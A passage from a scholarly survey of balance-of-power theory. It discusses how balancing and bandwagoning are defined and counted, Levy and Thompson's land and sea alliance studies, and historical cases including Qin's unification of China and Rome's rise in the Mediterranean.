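| States that took a side | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| All states, by final position | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| All states, by first choice | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Threatened states that took a side | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Great powers, by final position | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Other states, by final position | 3 | 16 | 19% |
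| Alliances | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| State-years (one state in one year) | 12 | 200 | 6% |
| All states, if balancing requires a motive of safety | 4 | 20 | 20% |

The most useful figure depends on the purpose. A ruler planning a bid for hegemony should worry about the three great powers, which may have most of the region's strength. Someone advising a small state on what its neighbours will do would learn more from the 19 per cent figure.

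The count depends on the date of observation in real cases too. Thirteen of the fifteen smaller European states (87 per cent) stayed out of the war in August 1914, but only six (40 per cent) were still neutral at the end.

### Who belongs in the total

It is often unclear which states had to respond to a threat. If a researcher adds ten distant states to the invented record and classes their inaction as hiding, balancing falls from 30 to 20 per cent, although no state has changed its behaviour. Portugal had little reason to act when Russia replaced Sweden as the strongest power on the Baltic, and calling its inaction hiding would make the word almost meaningless. A sensible rule would include only states that the rising power could reach with an army or fleet, or had made demands on. The researcher would have to apply this rule before looking at what each state did.

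Leaving out the aggressor's partners has the opposite effect. Schweller pointed out that Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder tried to explain European alliances before the two world wars without discussing the choices of Austria-Hungary and Turkey before the first, or of Italy and Japan before the second. He made a similar complaint about the political scientist Eric Labs, who concluded in 1992 that bandwagoning was the last choice of small states. Labs had excluded states that joined a conqueror for a share of the spoils, so his result covers only small states trying to keep what they had.

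How common balancing looks also depends on the kind of system. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that states balanced often in Europe but much less often in the global maritime system.

### What counts as bandwagoning

Waltz used "bandwagoning" to mean joining the stronger coalition and "balancing" to mean joining the weaker one. Walt kept both words but defined them by threat instead of strength, so a state bandwagons when it aligns with the source of the threat. The two definitions lead to the same classification when the strongest state is also the most threatening, but they can lead to different ones when it isn't. For example, the eleven countries that signed the North Atlantic Treaty with the United States in 1949 balanced against the Soviet Union by Walt's definition, but bandwagoned by a literal reading of Waltz's, because the United States was the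 stronger superpower.

Schroeder's definition is closer to Waltz's. A state bandwagons if it joins the stronger side for protection and other gains, even if this leaves it vulnerable to its protector and somewhat less independent. His definition covers much of what other writers call seeking shelter.

Schweller's definition includes siding with the strong for gain but excludes giving in to coercion, which he called capitulation because he thought bandwagoning should be voluntary. Hungary joined the Tripartite Pact mainly for land, so it bandwagoned by Schweller's definition, but by Walt's only if Germany was its chief threat. Yugoslavia joined under German pressure, which Walt would count as bandwagoning and Schweller would not.

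Walt's own definition of bandwagoning was not entirely consistent. In his work on Southwest Asia, he described it as an accommodation to pressure, in which the weaker state makes unequal concessions and accepts a subordinate role. Schweller found a later passage in the same work where Walt said that, strictly speaking, the word applies only to states that go over to the winning side voluntarily. A coder would count Yugoslavia as bandwagoning under the first definition but probably not under the second.

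Some alignments do not fit Walt's scheme. A state caught between two equally dangerous sides may join the stronger because it is safer to be among the winners. Schweller gives the example of Italy in 1701, at the start of the War of the Spanish Succession. Many Italians did not particularly like either the French or the Austrian dynasty, and they turned to Austria after its army beat the French at Chiari. This is bandwagoning by Waltz's definition, but by Walt's it is neither balancing nor bandwagoning, because neither side was clearly the greater threat.

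### The Nazi-Soviet pact under three definitions

On 23 August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union promised not to attack each other or help each other's enemies. A secret protocol divided eastern Europe between them. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and the Soviet army entered from the east on 17 September. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania the following summer, but it never joined Germany's war against Britain and France.

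| Definition | What the coder must decide | Most likely label | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walt | Which state threatened the Soviet Union most? | Bandwagoning, if it was Germany | Balancing, if it was Japan |
| Schroeder | Did it join the stronger side for protection and payoffs? | Bandwagoning, because of the land it gained | Hiding, if the main aim was to stay out of the war |
| Schweller | Did it side with a rising power for gain? | Bandwagoning | Buck-passing, if it wanted Britain and France to do the fighting |

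A coder who considered only the fighting in August 1939 could reasonably choose Japan as the main threat to the Soviet Union. Soviet and Japanese troops were fighting on the Mongolian border, and the main Soviet attack there began three days before the Soviet pact with Germany. Germany had been Japan's partner in an agreement against international communism since 1936, and the pact damaged that partnership so badly that the Japanese government resigned within days. Germany was still the greater danger, since it was stronger than Japan and Hitler had written openly about taking land from Russia.

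Under Waltz's definition, the pact could even count as balancing. In 1938 Britain and France together produced slightly more manufactured goods than Germany, so by that measure the Soviet Union was leaning towards the weaker side. After France fell in June 1940, the same policy meant leaning towards the stronger side. Comparing armies and aircraft would give a different initial balance of power, and the coder has to choose which measure to use.

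Schweller himself wondered whether the Soviet Union was bandwagoning to divert a German attack or passing the buck to Britain and France, and suggested that the two aims might be the same. If they are, researchers can't choose between the labels by finding more documents.

Documents did help with another part of the case. Someone who had only the published treaty, which looked like a promise to stay neutral, could have coded the pact as hiding. The American government published the German copy of the secret protocol in 1948. Although the Soviet government denied until 1989 that the protocol existed, its publication made hiding much harder to defend as a full description.

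### Schroeder's objection and the problem of motive

Schroeder thought definitions based on threat gave governments too easy an excuse. A state that joins the strong can almost always say it is balancing against someone else. Bavaria could name Austria when it allied with Napoleon in 1805, and Romania could name the Soviet Union when it turned to Germany in 1940. A coder who accepts every such explanation will record almost no bandwagoning.

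Later theorists added more explanations of this kind. In Steven David's theory of omnibalancing, the other threat can be domestic. The Elmans mention Joseph Grieco's "binding", a cooperative form of balancing in which a state tries to restrain a stronger partner by tying it into common institutions. Some governments do join alliances for these reasons, but a coder who accepts foreign enemies, domestic enemies and the wish to restrain an ally as motives can label almost any alignment as balancing.

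Schroeder's objection is serious, but researchers can partly answer it by checking a government's explanation against what it did. Bavaria had good reason to fear Austria, but it also accepted the Tyrol from Napoleon. Romania's fear was also real, because it had lost Bessarabia to the Soviet Union in June 1940. In 1941 its army recovered Bessarabia and then took Odessa, which had never been Romanian. The wish for protection explains Romania's alliance with Germany better than it explains the occupation of Odessa.

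Schroeder treats mixed motives inconsistently. He doubted that England was balancing in 1701 because it had other motives, yet his definition of bandwagoning allows for both protection and profit. His count of balancing may therefore leave out states that resisted from both fear and greed, while his count of bandwagoning includes states that joined the stronger side for the same reasons, which makes balancing look rarer. A fair coder would apply the same test to both, either ignoring motives or recording more than one for each state.

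Leaders' own explanations are unreliable evidence of motive, even in private. In July 1940 Stalin told the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, that the old European balance of power had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he did not want it restored. The remark suggests that he sided with Germany for gain, but he may have been speaking partly for German readers, since the Soviet government gave Berlin an account of the conversation. A year later, after Germany had invaded, he told Soviet radio listeners that the 1939 pact with Germany had won the country time to prepare its defences. Both statements were useful to him when he made them. Instructions to diplomats written before a decision are usually better evidence, although they too can be written to persuade colleagues.

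A government's preferences may also differ from what it does. Schweller quotes Walt's advice to look at what states preferred to do as well as what they did, but argues that Walt's own cases were poorly suited to this because every state in them faced an external threat. He borrows the political scientist Arnold Wolfers's comparison of such states to people in a burning house. Nearly all will run for the exits, which reveals little about their preferences. Schweller thought a harder test would be a state that balances to protect its long-term security when it is in no immediate danger.

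### Alliances, decisions, years and wars

A count of alliances gives a treaty between two states the same weight as one among twelve. Counting each state's decision to join corrects this but leaves out how long the decision lasted. After 1797, Austria returned to war with France four times and allied with it only once, so a count of decisions makes Austria a persistent balancer. Counting years instead shows that Austria was at peace with France, or on its side, for more than half of the period from 1792 to 1814.

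Counting state-years has its own drawback, because one old decision can supply hundreds of them. Portugal's alliance with England dates from the fourteenth century, so counting it once a year would produce more than six hundred observations. Most would record only that neither country had cancelled the treaty. A researcher can reduce the problem by counting only years when a government faced a new threat, a new demand or the expiry of a treaty.

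If each war counts as one case, balancing looks very successful. The wars against Napoleon and against Germany in the twentieth century all ended in victory for a large coalition. But this method yields only a handful of cases, and each hides much variation in how individual states behaved. The Napoleonic wars would count as one case of successful balancing, whatever the members of the final coalition had done before 1813.

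Researchers also have to decide which agreements count as alignment. In January 1934, when Germany had barely begun to rearm, it and Poland promised not to use force against each other. In 1939 Poland refused Germany's demands and fought. Schweller nonetheless lists Poland among the states that made pacts with Hitler as German military power grew, as a sign that states move towards a rising power. If non-aggression pacts count as alliances, Poland aligned with Germany. Counting only defence treaties would exclude the Polish pact, but also the Nazi-Soviet pact. Any list of alliances misses states that balance by arming themselves without an ally.

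Wartime choices are also hard to count, because the result may already be clear when a state chooses a side. In early 1945 the Allies agreed to invite states that had declared war on Germany or Japan by 1 March to the founding conference of the United Nations. Turkey, Egypt, Syria, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and several South American countries declared war on Germany in February or at the start of March. A simple count of declarations would show many cases of balancing just as Germany ceased to threaten any of these states. A coder who followed Walt's rule that states tend to join the winner near the end of a war would treat these declarations separately.

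### Balancing that prevents a war

Jack Levy raised a problem with studying only wars and open bids for hegemony. A strong state that expects its neighbours to unite against it may never make a bid, in which case balancing has worked but there is no war to count. The wars that do occur include many in which the strong state doubted that a coalition would form, so counting only those wars makes balancing look rarer and less effective than it is.

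Suppose that on ten occasions a state is strong enough to bid for hegemony. On six of them its neighbours make clear that they will resist, and it holds back. The other four lead to war, and the neighbours balance promptly in only one. A study of the wars alone would find prompt balancing in 25 per cent of cases, whereas a study of all ten occasions would find it in 70 per cent.

A crisis in 1875 shows how hard such cases are to count. France was rebuilding its army after its defeat by Prussia, and a Berlin newspaper published an article on whether war was in sight. Britain and Russia both warned Germany against attacking France. No war followed, and neither Britain nor Russia signed an alliance with France, so a list of wars or alliances would omit the episode. The warnings may have deterred a German attack, but the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, denied that he had planned one. Historians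 still disagree about his intentions, and if he was only trying to frighten France, the warnings did not prevent a war.

Studies that count only wars miss some submission as well as some balancing. A weak state may give a powerful neighbour what it wants before the neighbour threatens it, which leaves no war or alliance for a researcher to find. Finland after 1945, for example, kept its independence partly by avoiding policies that the Soviet Union would object to. How much of each behaviour these studies miss is unknown, so Levy's objection is a strong reason to distrust their percentages, but it does not show that the true share of balancing is higher.

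The objection could also make the theory impossible to refute, if its supporters count a coalition as balancing and the lack of one as successful deterrence. Vasquez pointed out that nobody can test a revised theory on the evidence that prompted the revision, so Levy's argument needs new predictions. One is that if expected resistance deters bids for hegemony, bids should come more often when the likely opponents are divided or busy elsewhere. Another is that the private papers of strong states should show leaders abandoning plans because they feared a coalition.

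### What better data could settle

Better data could settle several of these disputes. Historians can list the governments that faced a threat and did nothing. Archives may show whom those governments feared and whether they, like Greece in 1914, sought an ally and found none. The strong state's archives matter as much, since they are the best place to learn whether it held back because it expected resistance.

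Other disagreements are mostly about words. If everyone agrees that a state joined a conqueror to gain land, archival evidence can't settle whether that counts as bandwagoning. The Elmans report that Labs described one option for small states as "balancing and free riding", which another writer might call buck-passing. The dispute over whether hiding is a form of self-help is also mostly about words, and Schroeder called the Elmans' side of it "an elaborate word game".

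Researchers could improve these counts by recording the facts of each case before labeling it. For every state that a rising power could reach, a dataset could list whom its government feared, what it did first, what it did later, whether it armed or fought, and what land or money it asked for. Two people could code each case independently and publish their disagreements. Readers could then apply Walt's, Schroeder's or Schweller's definition to the same facts.

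## Five centuries of great-power alliances

Surveys like Schroeder's and lists like Walt's cannot show whether balancing becomes more common as the leading state grows stronger. Testing this requires a long-run measure of strength and a record of who allied against whom. Levy and Thompson combined the two for the great powers of the last five centuries, first on land and then at sea.

### Armies and alliances in Europe

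Levy and Thompson's 2005 study covers Europe from 1495 to 1999. They identified the leading land power by the size of its army and measured its strength as a share of the great powers' combined armies. They counted an alliance of other great powers against this state as balancing, and compared how often such alliances formed at different levels of the leader's share.

The other great powers showed a strong tendency to unite against the leader when its share was above about a third, but no particular tendency to do so when it was below that. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, summed up the result by saying that great powers had systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers.

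To see why a one-third share might matter, suppose that six great powers have 100 units of army between them. If the leader has 20 and the others have 16 each, any two of them outnumber it. If the leader has 34 and the others have about 13 each, it takes three. A leader of that size can hope to defeat its opponents two at a time, so staying out of a coalition against it becomes more dangerous. But a coalition of three is harder to assemble than a coalition of two, so the arithmetic alone did not guarantee the result.

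The finding is narrower than Waltz's claim that states have a reason to join the weaker side however large or small the strongest power's lead. It also weakens Schroeder's evidence somewhat, because a predominant state that faced no coalition counts against the narrower claim only if its share was high enough.

The two sides also counted differently. In autumn 1805, for example, a coalition opposed France, but it included only three of the other five great powers.

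Five centuries provide fewer independent cases than one might expect, because most of the years with a very strong land power belong to a handful of episodes: the Habsburgs in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Germany in the two world wars, and the Soviet Union after 1945. The alliance against Louis in 1701 had much the same core members as the one of 1689, so it adds less evidence than an independent case would.

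An alliance against a leading state can also cause that state to enlarge its army. France roughly doubled its army between the peace of the mid-1680s and the height of the war against the Grand Alliance of 1689, so some of its military lead was a response to the coalition. Its share rose by less than its army did because its enemies were raising troops too, but comparing shares and alliances in the same years cannot fully separate the effect of a state's lead on alliances from the effect of alliances on its lead.

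Counting soldiers is a crude way to measure power. Russia had the largest army in Europe in the 1850s but could not dislodge the British and French expedition that landed in the Crimea. The measure's advantage is that historians can estimate army sizes for both 1550 and 1950, which they cannot do for most alternatives.

### The leading sea power

The second study, from 2010, examined the same question for the global maritime system, the states with ocean-going navies that competed for overseas trade. It used naval strength in place of army size. In the long-run account of sea power that Thompson had developed with George Modelski, the lead passed from Portugal to the Netherlands, then to Britain, and then to the United States.

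Levy and Thompson expected states to balance less against leading sea powers than against leading land powers. They reasoned that a dominant army next door can end a state's independence, while a dominant navy can blockade a great power and take its colonies but cannot occupy an inland capital. A leading sea power also makes much of its money from trade with the states it might attack, so it cares more about their markets than their land.

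A larger share of power for the leader had brought more balancing on land, but Levy and Thompson found the reverse at sea. Greater concentration of naval power led to fewer and smaller opposing coalitions. It also led great powers to ally with the leader more often than against it, and in larger groups. Levy and Thompson concluded that the lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War did not contradict balance-of-power theory, because the theory had never applied to leading sea powers.

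A bigger naval lead produced less opposition, which is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that states resist concentrated power. Even if great powers were slower to react to a navy than to an army, a bigger lead should still have produced a little more opposition. Rivals may have been content with the leader, but they may also have given up. After Trafalgar in 1805, no likely combination of fleets could beat the British navy, and a government that saw this had little reason to join an alliance against it. A count of alliances does not show whether states stay out because they feel safe or because they expect to lose.

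The land and sea results also overlap. A great power that joined Britain against Napoleon was allying both against the leading land power and with the leading sea power, as were the NATO members that joined the United States against the Soviet Union. So some of the alliances with sea powers reflect fear of a land power. The best test would be how great powers treat a dominant navy when they don't fear any land power, but Europe has had few such periods.

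### Islands, navies and arms

David Blagden, a British scholar of international security, challenged the 2010 article in an exchange with Levy and Thompson the following year. He argued that they had conflated naval power with island position and left out internal balancing.

Britain and the United States had both a great navy and a sea between themselves and the other great powers, so their history cannot show which of the two kept coalitions away. Portugal and the Netherlands help separate the two, because they led at sea but had land borders. Philip II of Spain sent an army into Portugal in 1580 and took its crown, and in 1672 Louis XIV's troops overran much of the Dutch Republic while England attacked it by sea. Spain and France were much stronger on land than their victims, so neither attack was a coalition of the weak against a would-be hegemon. But the two cases show that a leading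 navy does not protect a state with an exposed land border, which supports Blagden's view that geography matters in its own right.

The Dutch case also supports Levy and Thompson. The Dutch had a land border and the leading navy, yet their neighbours did not fear that they would conquer Europe, because they had too few people and wanted trade. That fits an explanation based on a sea power's aims better than one based on the water separating it from its neighbours. Blagden seems to accept that sea powers alarm others less. His *Sea Power is Benign Power* (2014) urged Britain to return to a maritime strategy on the ground that it was less aggressive. The disagreement is mostly about the cause. If island position is what reassures other states, a continental power will not reassure them by building a fleet. Before 1914, Germany already had one of Europe's strongest armies when it began to build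 a great navy, and the navy made Britain more suspicious of it.

Leaving out internal balancing probably matters more at sea than on land, because a state resisting a dominant navy has to build ships, which it can do without an ally. Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 are the clearest example. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral behind them, had named Britain as Germany's most dangerous naval enemy in an 1897 memorandum. Germany made no alliance against Britain in those years, so a count of alliances omits the naval buildup entirely.

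Alliances do have one advantage over weapons as evidence, because they usually name or imply an enemy and weapons seldom do. *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Frendem 2016), also leaves out arming, mainly for lack of space, but one of its arguments bears on Blagden's objection. States that bandwagon build up their forces just as balancing states do, so Frendem considers "internal balancing" a misleading name for arming. Adding every increase in naval spending to the count would make balancing against Britain look far too common. A researcher could instead add only the programmes whose planning papers identify the target, as Tirpitz's memorandum did. This would probably narrow the gap between land and sea, but it is unclear by how much.

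### Threats from neighbours

A great power deciding whether to resist a potential hegemon usually has other enemies to think about. Frendem built a theory on this fact and tested it on the European great powers from 1683 to 1913. The theory distinguishes the danger that one state will subjugate all the others from the danger that a neighbour will take land or influence. The second danger is far more common and can be just as serious for the victim, as it was for Poland.

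Balancing against the potential hegemon can make a state's neighbours more dangerous. It uses up troops and money that the state needs elsewhere and gives the neighbours a chance to ally with the hegemon. Bandwagoning protects a state against its neighbours but makes a bid for hegemony more likely to succeed. In Frendem's theory, a great power compares the two risks.

| If the state balances, the danger from its neighbours is | If it bandwagons, a bid for hegemony is | Best policy |
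|---|---|---|
| Low | Likely | Balance |
| High | Unlikely | Bandwagon |
| High | Likely | Mix the two |

Prussia's peace with France in 1795 fits this reasoning, since it freed troops for the contest over Poland. Schweller has explained similar failures to balance by domestic politics, but Frendem thinks a state's neighbours are usually the main reason.

In the theory, an alliance combines its members' forces and reduces the danger they pose to each other, but each member also acquires the other's enemies, and outsiders may form an alliance in reply. A common rule of thumb holds that a state's neighbours are its enemies and its neighbours' neighbours are its friends, so alliances form a chequerboard. France's 1894 alliance with Russia, on the other side of Germany, fits that pattern. Frendem found that the pattern did not hold in general, since states tended to ally with one neighbour against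 another. Italy did so in 1882, when it joined Austria-Hungary and Germany largely out of anger at France.

Frendem reports that the quantitative and historical tests supported all the main predictions, and that alliances with potential hegemons were common. This is in tension with Mearsheimer's view that great powers almost never bandwagon. It can be consistent with Levy and Thompson's finding, since a strong leader may attract both allies and an opposing coalition, as Napoleon did.

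The tests are less decisive than they sound. A theory with two risks can explain almost any choice if the researcher judges the risks after seeing the choice, so the result depends on measuring them from geography and military strength alone, as Frendem does. But the theory and its tests both come from the history of the same few European powers, and the theory would be more convincing if it also held for great powers whose history wasn't used to develop it.

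Frendem offers a third explanation of why dominant sea powers meet so little resistance. Continental states rarely have the money for a great navy, because they have to guard against each other. An offshore state can keep them focused on each other by promising support to some and threatening others, a strategy Frendem calls "divide and deter". It needs to join the fighting only when this strategy fails.

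The War of American Independence fits this account well. France joined the war against Britain in 1778 and Spain in 1779, and the Dutch were fighting Britain by the end of 1780. None of the three was close to dominating Europe, and Frendem notes that France was unusually weak at the time. Britain had no major ally on the continent, and France kept out of the war between Austria and Prussia in 1778, so it could spend heavily on ships. The coalition helped the American colonies win their independence. Such a coalition is easier to explain if great powers usually tolerate a leading navy because they are busy watching each other than if they tolerate it simply because it wants only trade.

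### Shared interests and past favours

States may also ally with a stronger state because they want the same things it does. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Sweeney and Fritz, 2004) proposed an interest-based explanation of great-power alliances. On this kind of account, relative strength may have little to do with the choice, and a state may ally with either the stronger or the weaker side.

Austria and Prussia drew closer to Russia in 1833, although it had the largest army in Europe and bordered both of them. All three ruled parts of Poland, where Russia had just put down an uprising, and all three feared revolution. A researcher who classifies alliances only by power would call this bandwagoning, but neither Austria nor Prussia was giving in to Russia or joining a conquest. Such cases make bandwagoning look more like submission than it was. Alliances against the strong can be misread in the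 same way if the partners had other reasons to cooperate.

The weak point of such explanations is that interests are hard to measure. Researchers often compare two states' lists of allies and treat similar lists as a sign of shared interests. If they then use those interests to explain alliances, they are partly using alliances to explain alliances. Using lists from earlier years reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because alliances often last for decades.

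In *Correlates of political alignment*, Rudkevich (2014) studied which side states took in other states' conflicts, rather than relying on alliances. The data include all potential interventions in wars, lesser military disputes and sanctions, so unlike most lists of alliances, they cover governments that could have joined but did not. Leaders tended to repay earlier support and opposition, and seldom changed sides from one conflict to the next. They also avoided backing the leaders of unstable or unrepresentative states, who were less likely to be able to return the favour. Past favours counted for more when they were unambiguous and had required sacrifice.

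Obligations to allies explain which side states take in ordinary conflicts better than they explain it during a bid for hegemony. Austria, Prussia, Russia and Spain all changed sides during the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars. When one state can destroy the others, a government's obligations to its old allies seem to matter less than whether the enemy's army is nearby.

### The states these studies leave out

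Levy and Thompson, Sweeney and Fritz, and Frendem all studied great powers. Most of those states were weaker than the leader of their day, so the studies are evidence about whether weaker states resist the strong, but only for states strong enough to affect the outcome. The finding that great powers balance above a certain threshold gives no reason to expect the same of a state whose army is a hundredth the size of the leader's.

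Samples of great powers also omit states once they decline. Levy's 1983 list includes the Netherlands only from 1609 to 1713 and Sweden only from 1617 to 1721. Both went on making choices about stronger neighbours for centuries afterwards, and those omitted choices would be among the best evidence of how a state's policy changes when it loses its strength.

*Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis* (Carter 2022), a statistical study of small states, notes that early theories of alliances often focused on great powers or on states satisfied with the existing order. Yet states that want to overturn that order often draw strength from alliances with small and weak neighbours. A dataset of great powers can therefore record a coalition against the leader but miss the small states on the leader's side. For 1809, for example, it would show Austria and Britain fighting France, but not the Bavarian,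 Saxon and Württemberg troops who fought for Napoleon.

Frendem expects minor powers in general to seek a great power's help against rivals of their own size, as the Middle Eastern states that Walt studied did. A count limited to great powers would include none of this behavior.

The results may not even hold for great powers elsewhere. In their 2007 paper, Levy and Thompson wrote that the European and global systems of the last five centuries had distinctive arrangements that probably do not generalise to other systems. For most of the period, Europe had several great powers of roughly similar strength, and usually at least one rich offshore state that could pay for a coalition.

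## The record outside modern Europe

Levy and Thompson doubted that their European results would hold in other systems, but Waltz had written that hegemony led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". In October 2003 historians and political scientists met at Dartmouth College to test that claim on older and more distant systems, and Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth published the results in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007). They reasoned that because theorists had built the theory from European history, European evidence could count against it but could never show that it applied elsewhere.

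### How the 2007 project judged a system

The book's eight studies cover seven systems.

| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated most of the region, then fell to the Babylonians and the Medes. |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BC | A Greek alliance drove back the Persian invasion of 480–479 BC. |
| Mediterranean | Third and second centuries BC | Rome defeated every rival. |
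| India | 600–232 BC | The kingdom of Magadha grew into an empire over most of the subcontinent. |
| China | 656–221 BC | Qin conquered all the other states. |
| The Americas | AD 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, and Spain conquered both. |
| East Asia | AD 1300–1900 | China was the leading power for most of the period. |

Kaufman and colleagues called a system balanced if it had two or more great powers of comparable strength. They called it hierarchic if one state had political and military control over most of it, even if some neighbours stayed independent. The Roman Empire meets this test although it never controlled Parthia or most of the German tribes. Kaufman and colleagues defined hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, which let them ask how much of a system a state controlled rather than whether it was a hegemon.

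Their test of balancing was stricter than Walt's. They counted a state as balancing only if it acted to check a power that might dominate the whole system. If it joined that power against a local rival, they counted it as bandwagoning, even if the rival was the greater danger to that state. This lowers the share of cases that count as balancing. But they also counted copying a rival's army or administration as internal balancing, and they looked for failed attempts at balancing as well as successful ones.

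Hegemony was the outcome "over and over again". In the table, one state dominated six of the seven systems for a time, and Greece is the exception. Whether Greece is an exception depends on where the system ends, since Persia already ruled the Middle East from Egypt to the borders of India. Most Greeks did not resist Persia. The victors' monument at Delphi lists 31 resisting communities, out of several hundred in Greece. The alliance won because it included Athens, which had the largest Greek fleet, and Sparta, which had the best army. The sea also made it hard for Persia to supply an invasion.

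### Qin's conquest of China

China looked like a good case for Waltz's theory, and he had cited it. Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) traces more than three centuries in which one state after another grew strong but failed to dominate. An alliance led by Qi checked the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, and Jin checked Chu again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, overreached, and fell to a neighbour in 473. Wei tried to subdue two neighbours in the mid-fourth century, and Qi defeated it both times.

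Qin lay in the far west and was weaker than its main rivals when it began reforms in 356 BC. It gave land to every registered man and taxed nearly everything above subsistence. It conscripted the male population, rewarded success in battle with land and honours, and replaced nobles with appointed officials whose authority reached individual households. Most of these measures came from other states, especially Wei, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

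By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC (7 per cent), but 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BC (54 per cent). Other states responded to those 51 wars with alliances only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances. The other three beat Qin, though not badly enough to stop its rise.

Alliances against Qin seem to have worked better than fighting it alone. Qin won 47 of the 51 wars it started and three of the five in which others attacked it. Its three defeats by alliances probably account for half of the six wars it failed to win. The main problem was that alliances seldom formed and did not last. The six other leading states were busy taking land from one another, and they attacked each other in 27 of the 95 wars.

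Qin also worked hard to keep them apart:

- In 312 BC Chu and Qi, then the two strongest states, were allies. Qin offered Chu 600 li of land (a li is about half a kilometre) to leave the alliance. Chu left and received six. Its king attacked Qin in anger and lost while Qi looked on.
- In 284 BC a large alliance did form, but against Qi, which had looked like the strongest state for decades. Qin had encouraged it. Qi never recovered.
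- In 279 BC Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could attack Chu without danger to its rear. Zhao agreed, and Qin took the western half of Chu.
- In 260 BC, after two years of stalemate against Zhao, Qin bribed officials there to have the capable Zhao commander dismissed. Zhao then lost disastrously.
- In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin paid courtiers in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

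By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and the other six states together could no longer match it. Han Fei, a philosopher who lived through these decades, thought both policies open to a weak state led to ruin. A state that submitted to Qin lost its land piece by piece, while one that joined an alliance used up its strength rescuing neighbours that were about to fall anyway. Qin conquered Han in 230 BC and the last of the six, Qi, in 221, and each of the six fought alone at the end.

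### Hui's account of domination

Hui thinks that international relations theorists study what stops a would-be hegemon but neglect how it responds. Weaker states are protected because other states may unite against the hegemon and because conquest takes more resources the further it goes. An ambitious state can try to weaken both obstacles.

| Obstacle | Reply | What Qin did |
|---|---|---|
| Other states may combine. | Divide and conquer | It offered land and separate peace agreements, and paid officials at rival courts. |
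| Battles are costly and uncertain. | Deceit and brutality | It seized Wei's commander at peace talks, and killed defeated soldiers in such numbers that the losers could not rebuild. |
| Distant conquests are hard to supply and govern. | Reforms that strengthen the state | It took nearby land first, used it as a base, and ruled conquered states as counties. |

By the time the six states understood the danger, they could not easily copy the reforms, because they had already lost the land and people that reform required. Their own earlier reforms also made them easier to absorb, since a conqueror can give orders to a working bureaucracy it has captured but has to bargain with nobles one by one.

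In Hui's account, Europe followed a different course partly because its would-be hegemons were badly organised. The French kings and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed more than they could repay and sold public offices. They often won battles but could rarely hold what they had taken. France after 1789 conscripted its own citizens, taxed them directly and promoted officers on merit, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to doing what Qin had done. Hui suggests three reasons why he failed. France had to invent most of its methods, whereas Qin could draw on several centuries of other states' practice. France's sudden transformation also frightened other states, while Qin had begun from a position of weakness and could say it only wanted its old place back. Finally, Napoleon's neighbours had weaker administrations for him to take over than Qin's had.

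If this is right, alliances deserve less credit for Europe's survival than balance-of-power theorists give them. This does not contradict Levy and Thompson, who did not show that the alliances they counted defeated the strongest land powers.

Britain doesn't fit Hui's theory well. It borrowed enormous sums and paid foreign armies, both of which she lists as signs of weakness, yet it outlasted Napoleon. Its own officials collected most of the taxes that backed the loans, which probably explains the exception, but in that case the effect of borrowing depends on how a state does it. Hui also allows the same starting conditions to lead to different results, depending on how skilfully each side acts. That seems true to the history, but it makes the theory much more useful for explaining outcomes than for forecasting them.

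### Rome and the Greek states

Five great powers shared the Mediterranean in 220 BC: Rome, Carthage, Macedon, the Seleucid kingdom in Asia and the Ptolemaic kingdom in Egypt. Rome had defeated Carthage by 201, Macedon by 196 and the Seleucids by 188. Eckstein (2013), in *What is an empire*, dates Rome's predominance to that last victory, but argues that Rome did not yet have an empire in the Greek east. Direct rule came haphazardly and much later. Eckstein also thinks Rome's violence is a misleading explanation for its rise, since nearly all ancient states relied on threats and force.

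Weaker states helped Rome at each step of its expansion, usually because they feared a closer power more. In 204 BC a child inherited the throne of Egypt, and the kings of Macedon and the Seleucid Empire began seizing Egyptian possessions. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of systems with three great powers, includes this period among its cases and argues that when one of the three declines abruptly, the other two have a strong incentive to race for the spoils. The island republic of Rhodes and the kingdom of Pergamum saw Macedon as the nearest threat and balanced against it by appealing to Rome, which had only just finished its war with Carthage and would eventually rule them both.

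The pattern continued when the Seleucid king Antiochus III crossed to Greece in 192 BC. A Greek league that had fallen out with Rome had invited him, but Pergamum, Rhodes and even Macedon, which Rome had defeated, sided with the Romans. Pergamum and Rhodes received most of the land that Antiochus gave up. Eckstein names local rivalries and distance as obstacles to any coalition against Rome. In the Roman historian Livy's account, a Greek complains that the Romans who had freed the Greeks were far away, while the king of Macedon, a harsh master, was right beside them.

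Some states did try to resist Rome. Philip V of Macedon allied with Hannibal in 215 BC, but Carthage had just destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, so Philip may have been joining what looked like the winning side. His son Perseus fought Rome from 171 to 168 with few allies. The king of Pergamum had travelled to Italy to urge the Romans to attack Perseus.

Other Greeks looked for a middle course. The historian Polybius reports a debate between two leaders of the Achaean League, a federation of cities in southern Greece. Aristaenus argued that the league could not refuse Rome's requests and should carry them out promptly. Philopoemen wanted to insist on the league's treaty rights wherever it could. He agreed that the Greeks would one day have to obey Rome in everything, but asked whether they should hasten that day or delay it. The league had earlier improved its army, and it also renewed its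 alliance with Egypt. It kept its independence until 146 BC, when it fought Rome and lost.

### Chinese primacy in East Asia

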